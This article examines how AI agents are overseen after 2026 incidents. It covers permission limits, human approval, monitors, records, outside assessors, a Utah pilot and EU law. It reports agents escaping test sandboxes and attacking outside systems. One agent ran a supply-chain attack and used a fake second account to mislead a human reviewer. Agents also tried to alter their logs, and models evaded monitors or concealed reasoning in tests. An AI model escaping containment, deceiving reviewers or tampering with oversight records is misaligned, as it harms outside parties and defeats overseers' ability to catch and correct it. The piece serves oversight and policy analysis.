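AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening limits on internet access, adding monitoring during tests and redesigning the tests. AISI now expects staff to justify internet access each time.

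A business can't always be so strict, because an agent needs access to the payment system to pay refunds. But the business can limit that access. If the hotel's agent had been able to refund only the booking mentioned in the email it was answering, the other 40 refunds would have failed without anyone having to notice the mistake.

### Human approval depends on what the reviewer sees

A harness can also pause for a person's approval before it carries out an action. If it does this every time, an agent that makes 300 tool calls would take up 100 minutes of someone's time at 20 seconds per decision, and a person who has approved the first 200 may stop reading the requests. Most users therefore want to approve only the riskier actions, so someone has to decide in advance which those are.

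Human review stopped the most serious attack at AISI, but only narrowly. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* identifies the person who raised the alarm as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas. He warned the project's maintainer that the code was malicious. The agent argued with him in public and used a second account it had created to support its side. Demir did not know he was arguing with software, and he began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in his own sandbox, examined it with Claude's help, and confirmed that it was malicious.

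Reviewers inside AI companies face a milder version of this problem. A coding agent usually submits its work with an explanation of what it did and why, and reviewers tend to accept that explanation, according to the Oxford and SaferAI analysis. Demir had the advantage of being able to test the code himself. A manager approving a refund could similarly open the booking instead of reading the agent's summary.

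### Records help afterwards, if someone searches them

A complete record of an agent's actions lets investigators work out what happened and look for other cases. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records, but these left out some tests that also had internet access, so it widened the search to about 481 million records. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

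No team of people could have read 9.2 million records, so Anthropic relied on one of its own models to judge the others. Records are useful only if the agent can't change them. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that some of OpenAI's agents tried to alter the logs of their own activity. METR found no evidence that any of them had successfully tampered with their recorded reasoning.

### Automated monitors can block an action or report it later

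AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the now common practice of using one AI model to monitor another. The monitor reads the agent's actions, the reasoning the agent writes before acting, or both. Some monitors block an action before it happens, while others review the session afterwards.

Anthropic tested its monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new blocking monitors caught this kind of behaviour reliably. The cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5, its public model, would have stopped all three attacks. The filters in Claude Code's auto mode, which block dangerous actions when the agent works without step-by-step approval, would have stopped two. New monitors that review an agent's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 attack, the worst of the three, because they relied on the model's description of everything as simulated.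 An agent's reasoning can evidently mislead a monitor that reads it, much as it can mislead a human reviewer.

These results come from attacks that Anthropic already knew about. In real use, harmful sessions are rare, so false alarms become a problem. Suppose ten sessions in a million are harmful, and a monitor catches all ten but also flags 0.1% of the rest. Of the roughly 1,010 alarms someone then has to check, 99% are false. Help Net Security reports that in June, automatic systems narrowed down the cases from monitoring Anthropic's internal coding agents, and people at the company then read roughly 30 summaries a week.

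OpenAI's internal monitoring covered about 99.9% of its coding-agent traffic at the time. Reviews arrived about 30 minutes later, after a session had ended, so they could not stop an agent partway through a run and would have been too late for the hotel. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it extended monitoring to its customers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that a similar system checks for misaligned behaviour whenever Astra uses tools in external deployment, and that this takes significant computing power. OpenAI can therefore look for problems that no single customer would notice, though it still can't tell what each customer intended.

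When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. AISI gave the models hacking challenges with the filters switched off, while another model simulated the outside world. Both findings can be true, since a model may behave better at everyday programming and worse when someone asks it to hack. Customers would learn more from a test that resembled their own use than from either result.

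### Newer models are harder to monitor

AISI's 2 December report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

One of these properties is that models have needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, and a monitor can read that reasoning. AISI tested models on competition mathematics problems without letting them write any working. According to 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

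In another test, researchers asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused to try in 64% of episodes, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all episodes. The researchers tested a pre-release version of Mythos with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

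OpenAI also says that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and could sometimes avoid the company's internal monitors when testers told it to. Google DeepMind says that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors. Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests in which researchers asked models to avoid monitors, so we can't infer how often agents do so unprompted. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend towards harder-to-monitor models will reverse by itself.

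Limits on permissions don't depend on understanding a model's reasoning, so they should hold up better as monitoring weakens.

### Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it did

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. The team ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the agents had begun acting against outsiders on 25 July. The alert came from general network security because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

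Halting an agent prevents further harm but can't remove a malicious package from computers that have already installed it. The agent may also need a way to stop itself. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. A harness could include a tool that lets the model end its task and explain why.

### Most agents come with little safety information

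A business choosing an agent would want to know how it behaved in tests with its own tools and permissions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of information on 30 widely used agents, including chat assistants, browser agents and business software. Only four had a published safety assessment of the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and the index found no information about outside testing for 23.

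The index appeared in February 2026 and describes agents from the end of 2025, so it does not cover the reports that AI developers published after the summer's incidents. Those reports mostly concern models and the developers' own tests, so the hotel can't learn from them whether its software company has set a limit on refunds.

### Outside assessors see more than they can publish

Anthropic and OpenAI now give outsiders internal access to examine their work. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and fewer rights to publish. METR is also investigating the four hacking incidents under an extendable eight-week agreement. METR can read records from outside the incident period,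 and Anthropic's employees may give it confidential information.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

Redactions can keep readers from checking the evidence behind an assessor's conclusions, as happened with METR's report on the pace of research at Anthropic.

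Access also depends on the companies' consent, and sometimes on their government's wishes. AISI tests models under voluntary agreements. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic did not let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, and that no organisation outside the United States had access. Later that month, according to Politico, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their next models from AISI until American officials had tested them. AISI has since tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

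### Utah relaxes its checks in stages

Some regulators oversee a particular use of AI instead of the model. In October 2026, Becker's Hospital Review reported that Utah had approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a visit to a doctor. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it is issued. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and then checks a sample each week.

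If the first 100 prescriptions contained no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 without one, the upper limit falls to about 0.6%. Sampling is much less likely to catch rare mistakes. If one prescription in 200 were wrong and the physician checked 20 a week, they would find a wrong one in only about one week in ten.

These calculations assume that later patients resemble earlier ones, which is reasonable for acne. A doctor can also judge each decision quickly, and a poor choice from a list of skin treatments is unlikely to do lasting damage.

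A general agent meets none of these conditions. Its writing a hundred good emails is hardly any evidence of how it will reorganise a database. AISI's agents misbehaved on a difficult task, and checking their work on a hundred easy ones might not have revealed the problem. An agent may also behave differently when it is checked less often. In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

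The method could still work for a general agent if a company applied it to each type of action separately. The hotel's agent might be allowed to answer questions without prior approval after 100 approved replies, and to pay small refunds after 100 approved refunds. The company would keep human approval for anything it couldn't reverse, and restart the count whenever it changed the model or harness. A dozen types of action would require 1,200 approvals before the agent reached the second stage, and perhaps as many again a few months later when a better model came out. Many companies would probably find it cheaper to give the agent fewer tasks.

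### The EU may test whether its rules cover these incidents

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over agents that left their test environments and hacked other systems, according to a Bloomberg story that Reuters summarised on 4 December 2026. The investigations could begin that month. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission was asking both companies how they test and contain their models. Since August the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

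Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't apply, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The incidents occurred during such tests, but the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The companies can say that they intended only to run simulations. The Commission can reply that, regardless of intent, the agents entered real companies' systems.

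The Commission's second argument is that providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use, a duty that would mean little if everything before release were exempt. If the lawyers are right, the Act will not protect outsiders from an agent while its developer is testing it with the safeguards off, though it will protect them from the same agent a few weeks later, when customers are using it with the safeguards on.
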